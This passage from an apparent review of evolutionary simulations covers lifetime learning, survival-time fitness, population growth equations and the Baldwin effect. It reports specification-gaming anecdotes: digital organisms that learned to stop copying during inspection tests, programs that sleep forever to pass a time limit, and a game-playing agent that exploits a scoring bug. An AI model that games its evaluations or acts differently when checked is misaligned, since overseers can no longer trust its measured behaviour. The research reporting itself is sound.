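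This could matter a great deal because mutations are rare and blending uses up variation fast. The settings list a mutation probability of 0.001. If this applies once per newborn, a steady population of 1,000 prey has 1.2 million births in 200,000 steps but only about 1,200 mutants. Meanwhile, each child takes a random share $r$ of its trait from one parent and the rest from the other. For unrelated parents, the variance among children is on average

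$$E\!\left[r^2 + (1-r)^2\right] = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

of the variance among parents. A third of the variation disappears in each generation unless selection or mutation restores it. A population with twice as many births gets twice as many mutants, and so can evolve faster even if its agents are no more skilled. Counting births and generations in both runs would show whether this explains the gap.

The text also reports no replicate runs. With one curve per condition, readers can't tell how much two runs with the same kind of policy would differ by chance.

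The experiment therefore shows that traits rose further among trained agents in the reported runs, but not that learning during an agent's life speeds up the evolution of those traits.

A separate experiment by Yamada and colleagues bears more directly on the value of continued learning. They put 1,000 each of three kinds of agent into a world where agents had to come near each other to mate. One kind moved at random, one had trained policies that stayed fixed, and one had trained policies that learning kept updating. Newborns were the same kind as their parents, or one of the two kinds at random if the parents differed.

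The random movers died out among both prey and predators. Among the prey, the learners then replaced the agents with fixed policies, but among the predators these two kinds remained about equally common. Continued learning evidently gave the prey an advantage, at least in the run shown, but no physical traits evolved in this version.

It is also unclear whether each agent learned with its own network or many agents shared one. Each agent feeds a random identity number into its network so that different agents behave differently. Agents with their own networks would not need this number, which suggests that many agents share one. If they do, a newborn starts with everything the group has learned so far, and its own experience adds very little.

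### A world in which every newborn starts from scratch

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya built a shared world where agents clearly learn during their lifetimes. Each agent has its own network, which starts with random weights at birth. Agents inherit the weights of their reward function but nothing their parents learned.

Prey gain one unit of energy for each item of food, and predators gain 60% of the energy of the prey they eat. Agents use energy to move and to stay alive. An agent dies when its energy falls below zero, and at every step it also risks death with a probability that rises with age and is higher when energy is low. The chance of reproducing rises with energy, and prey need 20 to 30 units to breed while predators need 240 to 260. Unlike in Yamada and colleagues' rule, reproduction here depends on how well an agent has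 fed as well as on how long it has lived.

Under the standard settings, 10.24 million steps produced about 470 to 500 generations of prey, or about one every 21,000 steps. Gupta and colleagues gave each body about 240 times as long to learn. An agent in the shared world also has to survive while it learns. A newborn prey that takes too long to find food starves, so it benefits directly from learning fast. In separate trials, a body can fall over for 4 million steps without penalty, because its score depends only on how it performs at the end of training.

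Selection of this kind can favour a modest skill that is learned quickly over a better one that takes longer. Song and colleagues warn about this bias, but in a shared world the speed of learning is a real part of fitness. The bias is a fault if the experimenter wants to find the best robot, but a natural result if the aim is to model animals.

### Cost, control and realism

The largest shared-world simulations leave out learning. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 60,000 agents at once, each with its own network of 10,000 to 25,000 weights. The agents receive no reward, and their weights don't change during their lives. An agent that gathers enough resources copies itself, and the program adds a little random noise to the copy's weights.

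The table compares this system with two that include learning. The A100 and H100 are graphics processors for data centres.

| | Gupta and colleagues | Kanagawa and Doya | Bejjani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | separate trials | shared world | shared world |
| Lifetime learning | from scratch | from scratch | none |
| Size of a run | about 4,000 bodies in total | up to 450 prey and 50 predators at once | over 60,000 agents at once |
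| Time to learn | 5 million steps per body | about 21,000 steps per prey generation | none |
| Computing time | under 16 hours on 1,152 processors | about 40 hours on a machine with an A100 | about 10 hours on one H100 |

The computing times are not directly comparable because the physics and hardware differ, but they do show how each design uses computation. In separate trials, the computing time goes to long training, and one of Gupta and colleagues' runs totals about 20 billion steps of practice. These trials are easy to spread over many machines because the bodies never meet. In a shared world, all the agents must take each step together, and adding lifetime learning means updating hundreds of networks as the simulation runs.

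Song and colleagues shorten separate trials by training only as long as necessary. Their program trains a whole generation for 500 rounds, works out which bodies would survive, and estimates how fast each body learns. If the survivors learn more than 10% faster than the population average, it trains them all for another 100 rounds and checks again, up to 2,000 rounds. Training took between 584 and 1,064 rounds per body on average, depending on the task. Its best robots were about as good as those from runs with 3,000 rounds, with 65% to 81% less training.

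*ECo-MoE* (2026) takes a middle course by training a single controller for all bodies while the bodies evolve. It updates the controller several times for each update to the population of designs. The controller has several specialised parts, and the body determines how it uses them. Sharing one controller saves training, but it risks the usual bias towards familiar bodies.

Separate trials give an experimenter much more control. The experimenter can give every body the same amount of practice and retrain a body to check its score. Gupta and colleagues retrained each of their best bodies five times with new random seeds before analysing it. In a shared world, food, opponents and population size change together, and each agent lives only once. The agents also share the same history, so even thousands of them count as one run in a test of a setting's effect.

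Shared worlds can also end early in extinction. When Kanagawa and Doya raised the food supply by 20%, they had to run the simulation 13 times to get five runs without an extinction, so those five are a selected sample. In one extinction they examined, under a different setting, predators with a strong appetite for prey ate so many that they starved soon afterwards. Leaving out such runs can make a setting seem to favour restraint only because the worlds with greedier predators didn't last.

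Only repeated runs of the whole world can show how much of the outcome depends on chance, and recent work suggests that a lot does. In *Neuroevolution Arena*, Ge and Cheng (2026) built a grid with room for 10,000 cells, each with its own neural network. In some runs, evolution changed every layer. In others, evolution changed the first layer and reinforcement learning changed the rest, or reinforcement learning changed every layer while the cells continued to reproduce and face selection. Ge and Cheng ran each arrangement three times with each of two network designs.

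The runs with reinforcement learning reached higher fitness during training. Ge and Cheng then took one of the best controllers from each run, turned off learning and mutation, and let the controllers compete for space. The results depended on the network design and on which run a controller came from, and the winners of six-way contests changed with the run and the setting. A planned survival test could not separate the controllers because every one got the lowest possible result. If Ge and Cheng had done only one run of each kind, they could easily have reached a conclusion that the next run contradicted.

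Few systems combine realistic bodies with a realistic struggle to survive. Gupta and colleagues simulate bodies with mass, friction and joints, but each lives alone and never has to find food. Yamada and colleagues' agents can hunt, flee and starve, but are represented only as squares on a grid. In *Microcosmos*, Tensen, Regan and colleagues (2026) describe a general problem: most simulators are either too abstract or too slow for large populations. Their simulator models creatures as elastic chains swimming in a two-dimensional fluid, and its computing time grows only linearly with the number of particles.

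The size of a shared world can affect what evolves as well as how precisely it can be measured. In Bejjani and colleagues' world, agents with a compass learned over the generations to make long trips inland for food and return to the water, and they did so more reliably on large maps than on small ones. Shrinking a shared world to save money may therefore change the agents' behaviour, whereas running fewer separate trials mainly means trying fewer bodies.

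Separate trials are better for developing a good robot for a known task, as long as they include enough training for slow learners to show what they can do. A shared world is necessary for studying competition, predation or the disadvantages of learning while in danger. These studies need a budget for many repeat runs, including some in which the population dies out.

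## What survival time measures as fitness

Survival time means different things in different experiments. An experimenter can time each agent's life and choose the longest-lived as parents, which makes survival time an explicit fitness score. In a shared world like that of Yamada and colleagues, living agents keep getting chances to breed, and the program never compares lifespans. Ackley and Littman timed whole populations instead, from the start of a run until the last agent died.

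How long a population lasts is a poor guide to which of its agents selection favours. If agents never died and never bred, their population would last for ever without evolving. Selection can also favour agents that do less for the population as a whole. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of accounts from researchers who run evolution on computers, describes simulated organisms that could secrete a molecule that helped every organism nearby, but making it reduced the producer's own fitness. When the researchers increased this penalty, most populations quickly lost the genes for the molecule. A few kept them because those genes overlapped with genes for essential metabolism, and mutations could rarely change one without badly damaging the other.

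Population survival is also hard to measure well. Ge and Cheng's survival test was too harsh to distinguish between their controllers. It removed 97% of the cells and required the population to grow back to 5,000, which no controller's population did. Ge and Cheng recommend using separate pilot runs to set such thresholds, and recording the probability of extinction and the time to recover.

### How a longer life leads to more offspring

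Yamada and colleagues' birth rule makes it possible to work out exactly what a longer life is worth. Suppose $N$ prey are alive and there are $p$ births per living prey at each step, or $pN$ births in total. The program draws two parents at random for each birth, so any given prey has a $2/N$ chance of being one of them. A parent supplies half of the child's traits on average, so the child counts as half an offspring for each parent. A prey's expected genetic contribution per step is therefore

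$$pN \times \frac{2}{N} \times \frac{1}{2} = p$$

and over a life of $L$ steps it is $pL$. The population size cancels out.

An agent with birth rate $p$ and lifespan $L$ replaces itself when $pL = 1$. Prey have a birth rate of 0.006, so this takes about 167 steps. In that time, a prey can expect two children that each carry half of its traits. Predators have a birth rate of 0.003 and need about 333 steps. The traits an agent can expect to pass on are proportional to its lifespan, so expected lifespan is a fair measure of reproductive fitness in this world.

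The result assumes that an agent's traits do not affect how often it breeds and that the population size is stable. The first assumption fails when agents have to find a mate or gather food before breeding, because an agent that hides well may then live long and have no offspring. The second is needed because the timing of offspring also matters in a growing or shrinking population.

With only 50 predators alive, the guaranteed birth per step lets a predator replace itself in 50 steps instead of 333, so bad hunters can persist when predators are rare.

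A stable population also fixes the average lifespan. If births and deaths balance at $pN$ per step, each agent has on average a chance $p$ of dying at each step, so the average life lasts $1/p$ steps. For the prey this is 167 steps, however good they are at escaping. If all the prey became better at escaping, their population would grow, and it could stabilize only once deaths matched births again, which would return the average lifespan to 167 steps. A plot of average survival time over the generations could therefore stay flat while the agents improve a great deal. Comparing the lifespans of different types alive at the same time is much more informative.

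### When the longer-lived type loses

Suppose each child has a single parent. One type of agent lives 100 steps and has 0.010 offspring per step, so it leaves 1.0 offspring on average. Another type lives 60 steps and has 0.020 offspring per step, so it leaves 1.2. A program that picks parents by survival time would choose the long-lived type, although the short-lived type would take over if the agents bred on their own.

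Such trade-offs are likely wherever breeding uses up a parent's resources. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) describes a simulation in which a parent gives 40% of its energy to each child. Agents with less energy are more likely to die, so every birth increases the parent's risk of death. If the experimenter scored these agents by survival time, the score would penalize breeding.

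Abrantes and colleagues make a similar point about Neural MMO, a simulated world where agents forage for food and water. The published agents in this world learned to maximise their own survival, whereas evolution favours whatever helps genes survive and spread. Agents that learn only to stay alive may even unlearn mating.

### Why the timing of births matters

A more general formula covers all these cases. Let $l(x)$ be the chance that a newborn reaches age $x$, and $m(x)$ the expected number of offspring it has at that age. Its expected number of offspring over a lifetime is

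$$R = \sum_x l(x)\,m(x)$$

If $m(x)$ equals $p$ at every age, $R$ is $p$ times the average lifespan, as in Yamada and colleagues' world.

This total ignores when the offspring arrive. An early child can have children of its own while a late breeder is still waiting, and in a growing population this head start compounds like interest. To include it, let $B(t)$ be the number of births at time $t$. The parents of these newborns were born at various earlier times, so

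$$B(t) = \sum_x B(t-x)\,l(x)\,m(x)$$

If births grow at a steady rate $r$, then $B(t)$ is proportional to $e^{rt}$. Putting this into the equation and dividing both sides by $e^{rt}$ gives the Euler–Lotka equation:

$$1 = \sum_x e^{-rx}\,l(x)\,m(x)$$

The value of $r$ that solves it is the type's growth rate per step.

Suppose the members of two types all survive to breed, have two offspring each and then die. One type breeds at age 50, so $1 = 2e^{-50r}$ and its growth rate $r$ is $\ln 2/50$, or 0.0139 per step. The other breeds at age 100, so it lives twice as long but grows at only 0.0069 per step. After 1,000 steps, a single founder of the early-breeding type has about a million living descendants, compared with 1,024 for the late-breeding type.

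Under the equation, the earlier type that lives 100 steps has a growth rate of zero. If members of the other type all die at age 60, their number grows by about 0.6% per step and doubles every 110 steps, yet a survival score ranks them lower.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) proves that when one of two types has the higher long-run growth rate, its share of the population approaches 100%. Lo and Zhao show how long this takes when offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. The larger the gap between the growth rates, the faster the faster-growing type spreads. Starting out rare only delays its spread, and the delay grows with the logarithm of its initial rarity. If the early breeders start as one agent among 1,000 late breeders, they match the late breeders in number after about 1,000 steps, unless they die out by chance first.

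In a stable population $r$ is zero, so the factor $e^{-rx}$ equals 1 at every age and the timing of births makes no difference. In a shrinking population, late breeders have the advantage. If the two types left half an offspring each instead of two, the early breeders would decline at a rate of 0.0139 per step and the late breeders at only 0.0069.

Predator and prey populations often rise and fall in cycles, so the best age to breed can change during a run. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, a cycle lasts about a million steps, or nearly 50 generations of prey. Selection could favor early breeding for many generations and then favor later breeding. An experimenter who sampled the population once might mistake one phase of the cycle for a lasting trend.

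### Births and deaths that depend on energy

Giving each agent a store of energy, as in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, lets a simulation avoid assuming that every living agent breeds at the same rate. Two functions then determine deaths and births from the agents' energy.

The hazard function gives the chance of dying at each step, which rises with age $x$ and falls with energy $E$. In that simulation it is equivalent to

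$$h(x,E) = \frac{\kappa_h\,\alpha_x\,e^{\beta_x x}}{1 + e^{\beta_h E}/\alpha_E}$$

Storing more energy increases the denominator and pushes the risk towards zero, while the numerator grows exponentially with age. The other symbols are constants that the designer sets. The formula multiplies the two effects, so hunger adds little risk for a young agent. The program therefore also kills any agent whose energy falls below zero. Kanagawa and Doya's earlier version adds the two effects, so either hunger or old age alone can kill an agent.

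The birth function gives the chance of having a child at each step:

$$b(E) = \frac{\kappa_b}{1+\exp(\zeta - \beta_b E)}$$

This is an S-shaped curve. The chance stays close to zero at low energy, reaches half its maximum at $E = \zeta/\beta_b$, and then levels off at $\kappa_b$. (The 2024 paper prints its version without the minus sign in front of $\beta_b$, which would make well-fed agents breed less, contrary to its text.)

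Suppose the maximum chance is 0.01 per step, $\beta_b$ is 0.5 and the curve reaches half its height at 25 units of energy. An agent that hides, keeps its energy at 15 and lives 1,000 steps has 0.07 offspring on average. One that forages in the open, keeps its energy at 30 and lives 300 steps has 2.8. Under Yamada and colleagues' rule, the hider would have more than three times as many offspring as the forager.

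Survival still matters when reproduction depends on energy, since a dead agent cannot breed. But the designer's choice of these curves also determines how much a longer life counts compared with a higher energy level, so any report of the results should state them. A type's fitness is still its growth rate, which the experimenter can calculate from recorded births and deaths by age using the Euler–Lotka equation.

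### Long lives without the intended skill

Even where survival time is a fair measure of fitness, it may reward something other than the skill the designer wants. Yamada and colleagues' prey never starve, so they lose nothing by hiding. Khadka and Tumer's robots received a small reward for every step they stayed upright, and at first they learned to balance on the spot.

Doing nothing is often the easiest way to pass a survival test. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it. In one project, the fitness function limited the processor time a candidate program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever because sleeping uses no processor time.

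A stranger case in the same collection involved digital organisms that copy themselves. Charles Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster, so he tested every mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady at first, then began to rise again. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as those in the normal environment. This helped, but certain tasks sped up copying, and the organisms evolved to perform them only some of the time, so a fraction of the fast copiers still passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

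Sometimes the program fails to register a death. In another of the collected cases, an evolved player of the video game Q\*bert lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The player scored points for the kill, but a bug kept the game from deducting a life, so the player could repeat this until the time limit. It would have received a very high survival score despite dying repeatedly.

Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* describes PolyWorld, a flat world of agents that can eat, mate, fight and move. During an agent's life, its neural network changes according to which neurons are active together, without any reward. Two agents that touch can have a child if both try to mate, and an agent that dies turns into food. Once a population can sustain its numbers by breeding, "there is no fitness function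 except survival".

Early runs of PolyWorld kept producing what Yaeger calls "indolent cannibals", agents that stayed close to their parents and offspring, mated with them, fought them, killed them and ate them. Parents gave up no energy to have a child, yet every newborn arrived with a supply of it, so parents could gain energy by eating their children. On *Polyworld Movies*, a later web page of recordings from the simulation, Yaeger gives this as the main explanation for the behaviour.

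The original paper instead concludes that the chief benefit of staying together was a ready supply of mates. When Yaeger removed the food that dead agents normally left behind, cannibal populations still emerged. This explanation is better supported than the later account because it rests on a direct test, though the test does not show how much the free food added when it was available. So it is too simple to describe the cannibals as agents that bred offspring in order to eat them.

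The case also shows why counting only offspring that live long enough to breed is better than counting all births. An agent that has ten children and eats nine of them has many offspring but adds little to later generations.

Other PolyWorld populations survived on equally simple habits. In a world without barriers, where agents that left one side reappeared on the other, they ran straight ahead at full speed and constantly tried to eat and mate, and they bumped into enough food and partners to survive. "Edge runners" circled the boundary of the world, where they found mates and the remains of other runners. Some later ran for most of their lives and then stopped near the end to have three or four offspring with passing runners. In a world where falling off the edge meant death, agents turned in constant circles.

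Yaeger had built PolyWorld assuming that evolution would put the agents' vision to use, but all of these habits would have worked just as well for blind agents. The habits were good solutions to the worlds the agents lived in. The edge runners bred fast enough to fill the world to its population limit, which kept agents with other habits from reproducing.

### Making survival depend on skill

The most direct way to discourage idleness is to make agents lose energy even when they do nothing. Agents in PolyWorld lose a fixed amount of energy at each step, plus more for every action and for the size of their neural networks. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, an agent that never moves still has to eat about once every 1,000 steps.

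These energy losses need careful tuning. Kanagawa and Doya ran each of several settings ten times for about a million steps. With a basic loss of 0.001 units of energy per step, no population died out. At 0.0015, three of the ten did, and at 0.002, nine did. Doubling the energy used for movement instead wiped out all ten.

Long average lifetimes can also reflect an easy world rather than well-adapted agents. When Kanagawa and Doya kept the food supply the same but shrank the world by a quarter, the agents' average lifetime rose from about 6,300 steps to about 121,000, yet their inherited traits hardly changed over the run. Kanagawa and Doya attribute the lack of change to weak selection, since almost any agent could find enough food. Longer lives also leave time for fewer generations in a run of fixed length, which may also have contributed.

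An age limit stops an agent that hides successfully from breeding indefinitely. With Yamada and colleagues' birth rate for prey, a limit of 500 steps would cap any agent's expected number of offspring at 3. That is still three times what it needs to replace itself, so the limit would reduce the advantage of hiding without removing it. In PolyWorld, maximum lifespan is an inherited trait, which Yaeger keeps within fixed bounds. Without bounds, selection could raise the limit whenever a longer life brought more offspring.

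A breeding threshold addresses hiding more directly, because an agent has to gather food before it can reproduce. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, a predator gains about 6 to 10 units of energy from each catch. A predator starting with no energy would need roughly 25 to 40 catches to breed, even if it used up none of what it gained, so one that merely stays alive leaves almost no offspring.

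Agents in PolyWorld could at first gain energy by having children and eating them. Yaeger then made each parent give its child a share of its own energy, so parents as a group could no longer gain energy this way. One parent still could, because the child also carried energy from the other parent. After the change, cannibalism shrank to occasional outbreaks near the corners of the world, where agents with poor control of their movements tended to collect.

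A designer can also score agents on a task alongside survival. PolyWorld does this at the start of a run, before the population can sustain itself. The score rewards eating, mating, living out a full lifespan, dying with energy in reserve, and moving. The program divides each part by its highest possible value and multiplies it by an adjustable weight. When too few agents remain, it can create new ones by crossing high scorers. Without such help, a population of random agents may die out before any can feed and breed reliably.

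Task scores also have loopholes. Lehman and colleagues describe how Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average ground speed, hoping they would evolve to walk. Instead, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that gained speed by falling over. Yaeger's *Polyworld Movies* describes a run that selected agents for the complexity of their neural activity. Complexity rose to about three times the level in runs with natural selection, but the agents never took much notice of food.

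Food eaten, distance covered and the number of offspring that live to breed can reveal a population that survives by hiding or standing still. It is often safer to record these scores without using them to choose parents, because agents cannot evolve to exploit a score that has no effect on who reproduces. Lehman and colleagues also advise experimenters to watch their simulations regularly, since a few minutes of video can expose a trick that doesn't show up in the scores.

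## When lifetime learning works against selection

Learning can keep agents alive long enough to breed, but it also changes which inherited traits selection favours. Sometimes it leads a population to evolve good innate behaviour that mutation and selection would almost never produce on their own. In other cases, it keeps bad genes in the population, or agents learn to stop breeding.

### How learning can guide evolution

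Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, use a deliberately extreme model to show how lifetime learning can help selection. Each organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. The gene makes its connection present, absent, or switchable by the organism during its life. Only one arrangement of the connections is useful, so an organism with 19 of the 20 right does no better than one with none right.

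There are $2^{20}$ arrangements, or about a million. Without learning, selection cannot narrow the search, because an almost correct arrangement gives no fitness advantage. Even an organism born with the right arrangement would usually fail to pass it on, since its children would inherit a mix of its genes and those of an ordinary mate.

With learning, each organism gets up to 1,000 trials. On each trial it sets all its switches at random, and it keeps the settings if they complete the right network. An organism with ten correct genes and ten switches has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success per trial and a 62% chance over its life. An organism with even one wrong gene can never succeed. Learning therefore makes ten correct genes useful, provided the other ten are switches. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes this as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise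 be useless.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$1 + \frac{19n}{1000}$$

where $n$ is the number of trials left when the organism finds the network. One that never finds it scores 1, and one that finds it almost at once scores nearly 20.

The first generation has 1,000 organisms with random genes, half of them switches and a quarter each of the two fixed types. A random gene produces the right connection half the time, because a quarter of the genes are fixed correctly and another quarter are switches that happen to be set correctly. Each trial by a random newborn therefore has a 1 in $2^{20}$ chance of success, the same as a new organism with 20 random fixed connections. A generation of 1,000 organisms can make a million trials. Hinton and Nowlan conclude that a learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as a whole new organism. It is slightly less useful because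 an organism's trials all share the same fixed genes, and only about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrongly fixed gene.

Only the populations that learned found the network. Correct genes then began to replace switches, because organisms with fewer switches found the network sooner and left more offspring. In this process, called the Baldwin effect, learning changes which genes selection favours, but inheritance remains strictly Darwinian because organisms do not pass on their switch settings.

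Hinton and Nowlan point out that learning helps in this way only when evolution would struggle to find the solution without it, and only when the organism can recognise success, or at least improvement. They assume this ability in their model, whereas an agent in a simulated world needs a suitable reward.

### Why learned behaviour rarely becomes fully innate

Learning makes the right network reachable, but it also weakens selection for making the last connections innate. The table shows the results of the formula above for organisms whose other genes are all correct.

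| Switches left | Average trials used | Relative chance of becoming a parent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 639 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 440 | 11.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.96 |
| 0 | 1 | 19.98 |

Replacing the tenth switch with a correct gene raises an organism's chance of becoming a parent by 48%. Replacing the last one raises it by only 0.1%, because an organism with one switch needs just two trials on average. Hinton and Nowlan also saw very little selection for the last few connections in their simulation.

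*What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity* (Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths, 2020) reports that other theoretical work also found that learning speeds up the appearance of useful behaviour but slows its genetic fixation. The paper's own simulations test which behaviours become innate first. Each organism needs a set of traits, and each trait is either innate or learned with some chance of failure. Traits were most likely to become innate if they were hard to learn, contributed a lot to fitness, or were necessary for other traits to be useful. In a predator-prey world, this would favour innate fear of predators over an innate preference for one food among many, since prey may die before they learn to avoid predators.

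The ability to learn can evolve. In Watson and Wiles (2002), *The rise and fall of learning*, agents must eat food and avoid toxin. They inherit a small network's starting weights and a learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each experience. The food pattern never changes, while the toxin pattern changes every day of an agent's life. With a high learning rate, large corrections overshoot, and an agent can swing from one mistake to another.

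The average learning rate rose for about 100 generations, as selection favoured agents that could learn the task at all. Once nearly all of them could, the rate fell sharply, although the agents kept eating the right things. By then they were born with a much stronger response to food. The learning rate never fell to zero, which Watson and Wiles attribute to mutation and the changing toxins.

While the learning rate was high, the agents' innate behaviour got worse. Their untrained response to food fell below the level expected from random weights, in too many runs for chance to be a likely explanation. Watson and Wiles suggest that small starting weights made it easier for a fast learner to find the right response, so selection favoured newborns that learned well over those that already behaved well. These agents learn from the correct answer rather than from a reward, but the same trade-off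 can arise in reinforcement learning.

Learning should persist if the right behaviour changes within a lifetime. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018) evolved controllers for a simulated cheetah that had to run forwards in some episodes and backwards in others. With Darwinian inheritance, evolution raised the learning rate, and the cheetahs learned to run in whichever direction the episode required. With Lamarckian inheritance, the learning rate became very low and the cheetahs ran only backwards. There were only two runs with each type of inheritance, so the comparison needs repeating.

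### Agents that unlearned mating

In Hinton and Nowlan's model, an organism that learns successfully always has a better chance of becoming a parent. This may not hold when agents decide for themselves whether to breed. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben simulated such agents and found that they learned to avoid mating.

The world is a grid of 200 by 200 cells with 500 agents, 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. An edible plant gives energy, and a poisonous one takes away twice as much. Every action, including doing nothing, uses energy. Agents die when they run out of energy or reach an age of 7,300 steps. From the age of 1,000 steps, an agent can propose mating to a nearby agent. If the other accepts, they have one child, and each parent gives the child a third of its own energy.

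An agent chooses actions using inherited preferences, which stay fixed for life, and learned preferences, which its children do not receive. If $g_i$ is the inherited preference for action $i$ and $l_i$ the learned one, each scaled so that all the preferences add up to 1, the chance of choosing that action is

$$p_i = \frac{l_i\,(1+g_i)}{\sum_j l_j\,(1+g_j)}$$

The learned preference multiplies the inherited one, so learning can override inheritance. An inherited liking for mating can at most double its weight, and if the learned preference for mating falls to zero, the agent will not choose to mate. It may still mate by chance, because agents act at random half the time when newborn and 5% of the time from age 2,000.

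In the initial version, the reward for each action was the energy it gained or lost. An adult with 9,000 units of energy lost 3,000 by mating, far more than by taking a step, and the reward included nothing for the child. The penalty grew with the agent's energy, so the best-fed agents were trained most strongly against mating.

Populations that evolved without learning died out after about 1,000 steps. Those that also learned from energy lasted much longer, but they had almost vanished by step 15,000. The number of matings fell towards zero, and agents bred only about once every 3,000 steps. Each mating produces one child, so an agent has to mate twice to replace itself. At that rate it would need about 6,000 steps of adult life, which would take it almost to the age limit, but the average age was only about 1,000 steps.

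Griffioen and colleagues then replaced the energy penalty for mating with a fixed reward of 0, 10,000 or 1,000,000. The population survived with all three rewards. A reward of zero was enough because every other action except eating used energy and brought a negative reward. Higher rewards led to more mating and generally to faster improvement in choosing the right plants.

Without learning, the population was extinct by about step 1,000. The founders were at most 365 steps old at the start, so none could mate before step 635, and selection had hardly begun by then. These early extinctions therefore do not show that evolution is bad at solving this task. Learning kept enough agents alive until they could breed.

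Griffioen and colleagues counted the agents' actions and found that many had learned to do nothing, which saved energy. Over the first 1,000 steps, learners chose edible plants over poisonous ones no more reliably than agents that could not learn.

### How learning hides inherited differences

Agents that survive by doing nothing can reproduce even if they carry genes for bad foraging. This is an example of the hiding effect, in which learning weakens selection by making genetically different agents perform alike.

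Bennati, Aguilar and Helbing (2017), in *How intelligence can change the course of evolution*, give a formula that shows how it comes about. Agents feed on two resources, and an inherited aptitude $a$ between 0 and 1 sets their skill at the first. Their skill at the second is $1-a$, so getting better at one means getting worse at the other. Learning can shift either skill by up to $\delta$, but not above 1. The agent's fitness is

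$$W = \alpha\,\min(1,\,a+\delta)^q + (1-\alpha)\,\min(1,\,1-a+\delta)^q - c\,\delta$$

where $\alpha$ is the first resource's share of the food, $q$ sets how much specialising pays, and $c$ is the cost of being able to learn. With equal amounts of both resources, $q=2$ and no cost, the fitness values are as follows.

| How far learning can shift a skill ($\delta$) | Specialist ($a=1$) | In between ($a=0.75$) | Generalist ($a=0.5$) |
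|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without learning, the specialist is the fittest. With moderate learning, the generalist is fitter because it can become fully skilled at either resource. With still more learning, every aptitude from 0.25 to 0.75 gives the same fitness, so selection no longer favors any value in that range over another.

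Bennati and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations where the available resource changed with the seasons. Agents that couldn't learn split into two groups of specialists, while agents that could learn became generalists. So when a trait evolves differently with learning, it may be because learning changed which value is best, rather than because the trait escaped selection.

When agents could learn which action to take but not improve the skill itself, their inherited aptitude for the skill evolved faster than in agents that learned nothing. Aptitude evolved more slowly when agents could also learn the skill. Learning seems most likely to hide an inherited trait from selection when it can replace what the trait provides.

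Griffioen and colleagues tested for hiding by making their world easier, so that a poisonous plant took away only as much energy as an edible one gave. Populations then survived both with and without learning, but those without learning got better at choosing edible plants faster and stored more energy. Griffioen and colleagues interpret this as a clear hiding effect, because learning kept alive poor foragers that selection would otherwise have removed.

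Hiding is a plausible cause, but the learners also mated much less often. This difference appeared within the first 5,000 steps, before the populations differed in size or in how well they chose plants. With fewer births, selection has fewer new individuals to act on, so evolution would have been slower even without hiding. The learners' random actions could also have lowered their scores for choosing plants, whatever genes they carried. Separating these causes would require testing newborns from both populations with learning and random exploration switched off.

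The populations without learning lost part of their lead. Once they reached the limit of about 2,000 agents, the agents had large stores of energy and could breed only when a place became free. Selection then favoured readiness to mate over careful eating, and the share of edible plants in their diet fell.

Griffioen and colleagues also stress that hiding can save a population. Strict selection removes bad foragers quickly, but in the harsher world it would have removed every agent. Hiding keeps some mediocre agents alive to reproduce, and better foragers may appear in later generations. Hiding has no such benefit in a program that always refills the population to a fixed size, because the population cannot die out.

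### When an inherited goal decays

Good innate behaviour can weaken selection on the goal that first produced it. Ackley and Littman saw this in their 1991 system, where agents inherit a starting policy and an evaluation network that supplies the reward. They called it shielding, because a good inherited policy protects a bad evaluation network from selection.

Suppose a population begins with agents that flee carnivores only after learning to do so. At first, selection keeps the evaluation network accurate, because agents that learn to approach carnivores die young. Over the generations, fleeing becomes innate. Newborns then flee however their evaluation network rates carnivores, so mutations that spoil the evaluation no longer kill them straight away and can build up.

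The damage remains because the agents keep learning from changes in their evaluation. If a faulty network rates a nearby carnivore at 0.5 and an empty field at 0.3, an agent that escapes receives a reward of −0.2 and becomes less likely to flee next time. An agent that meets few carnivores or learns slowly may die of something else before it loses the instinct to flee, so selection acts only weakly against the fault. If the agent learns quickly, the fault soon becomes dangerous and selection can remove it.

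Ackley and Littman kept one successful population running far beyond the experiment's original time limit, and it died out after several million steps. The decay of inherited goals is a plausible explanation, but one run is not enough to establish the cause, since populations of this kind can also die out through bad luck or a surge in carnivores.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's rebuilt version covers only the short term. They ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population and stopped every trial at 2,000 steps, so the averages below count a population that was still alive then as having lasted 2,000 steps.

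| Neural-network agents | Average time until extinction (steps) | Trials still running at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

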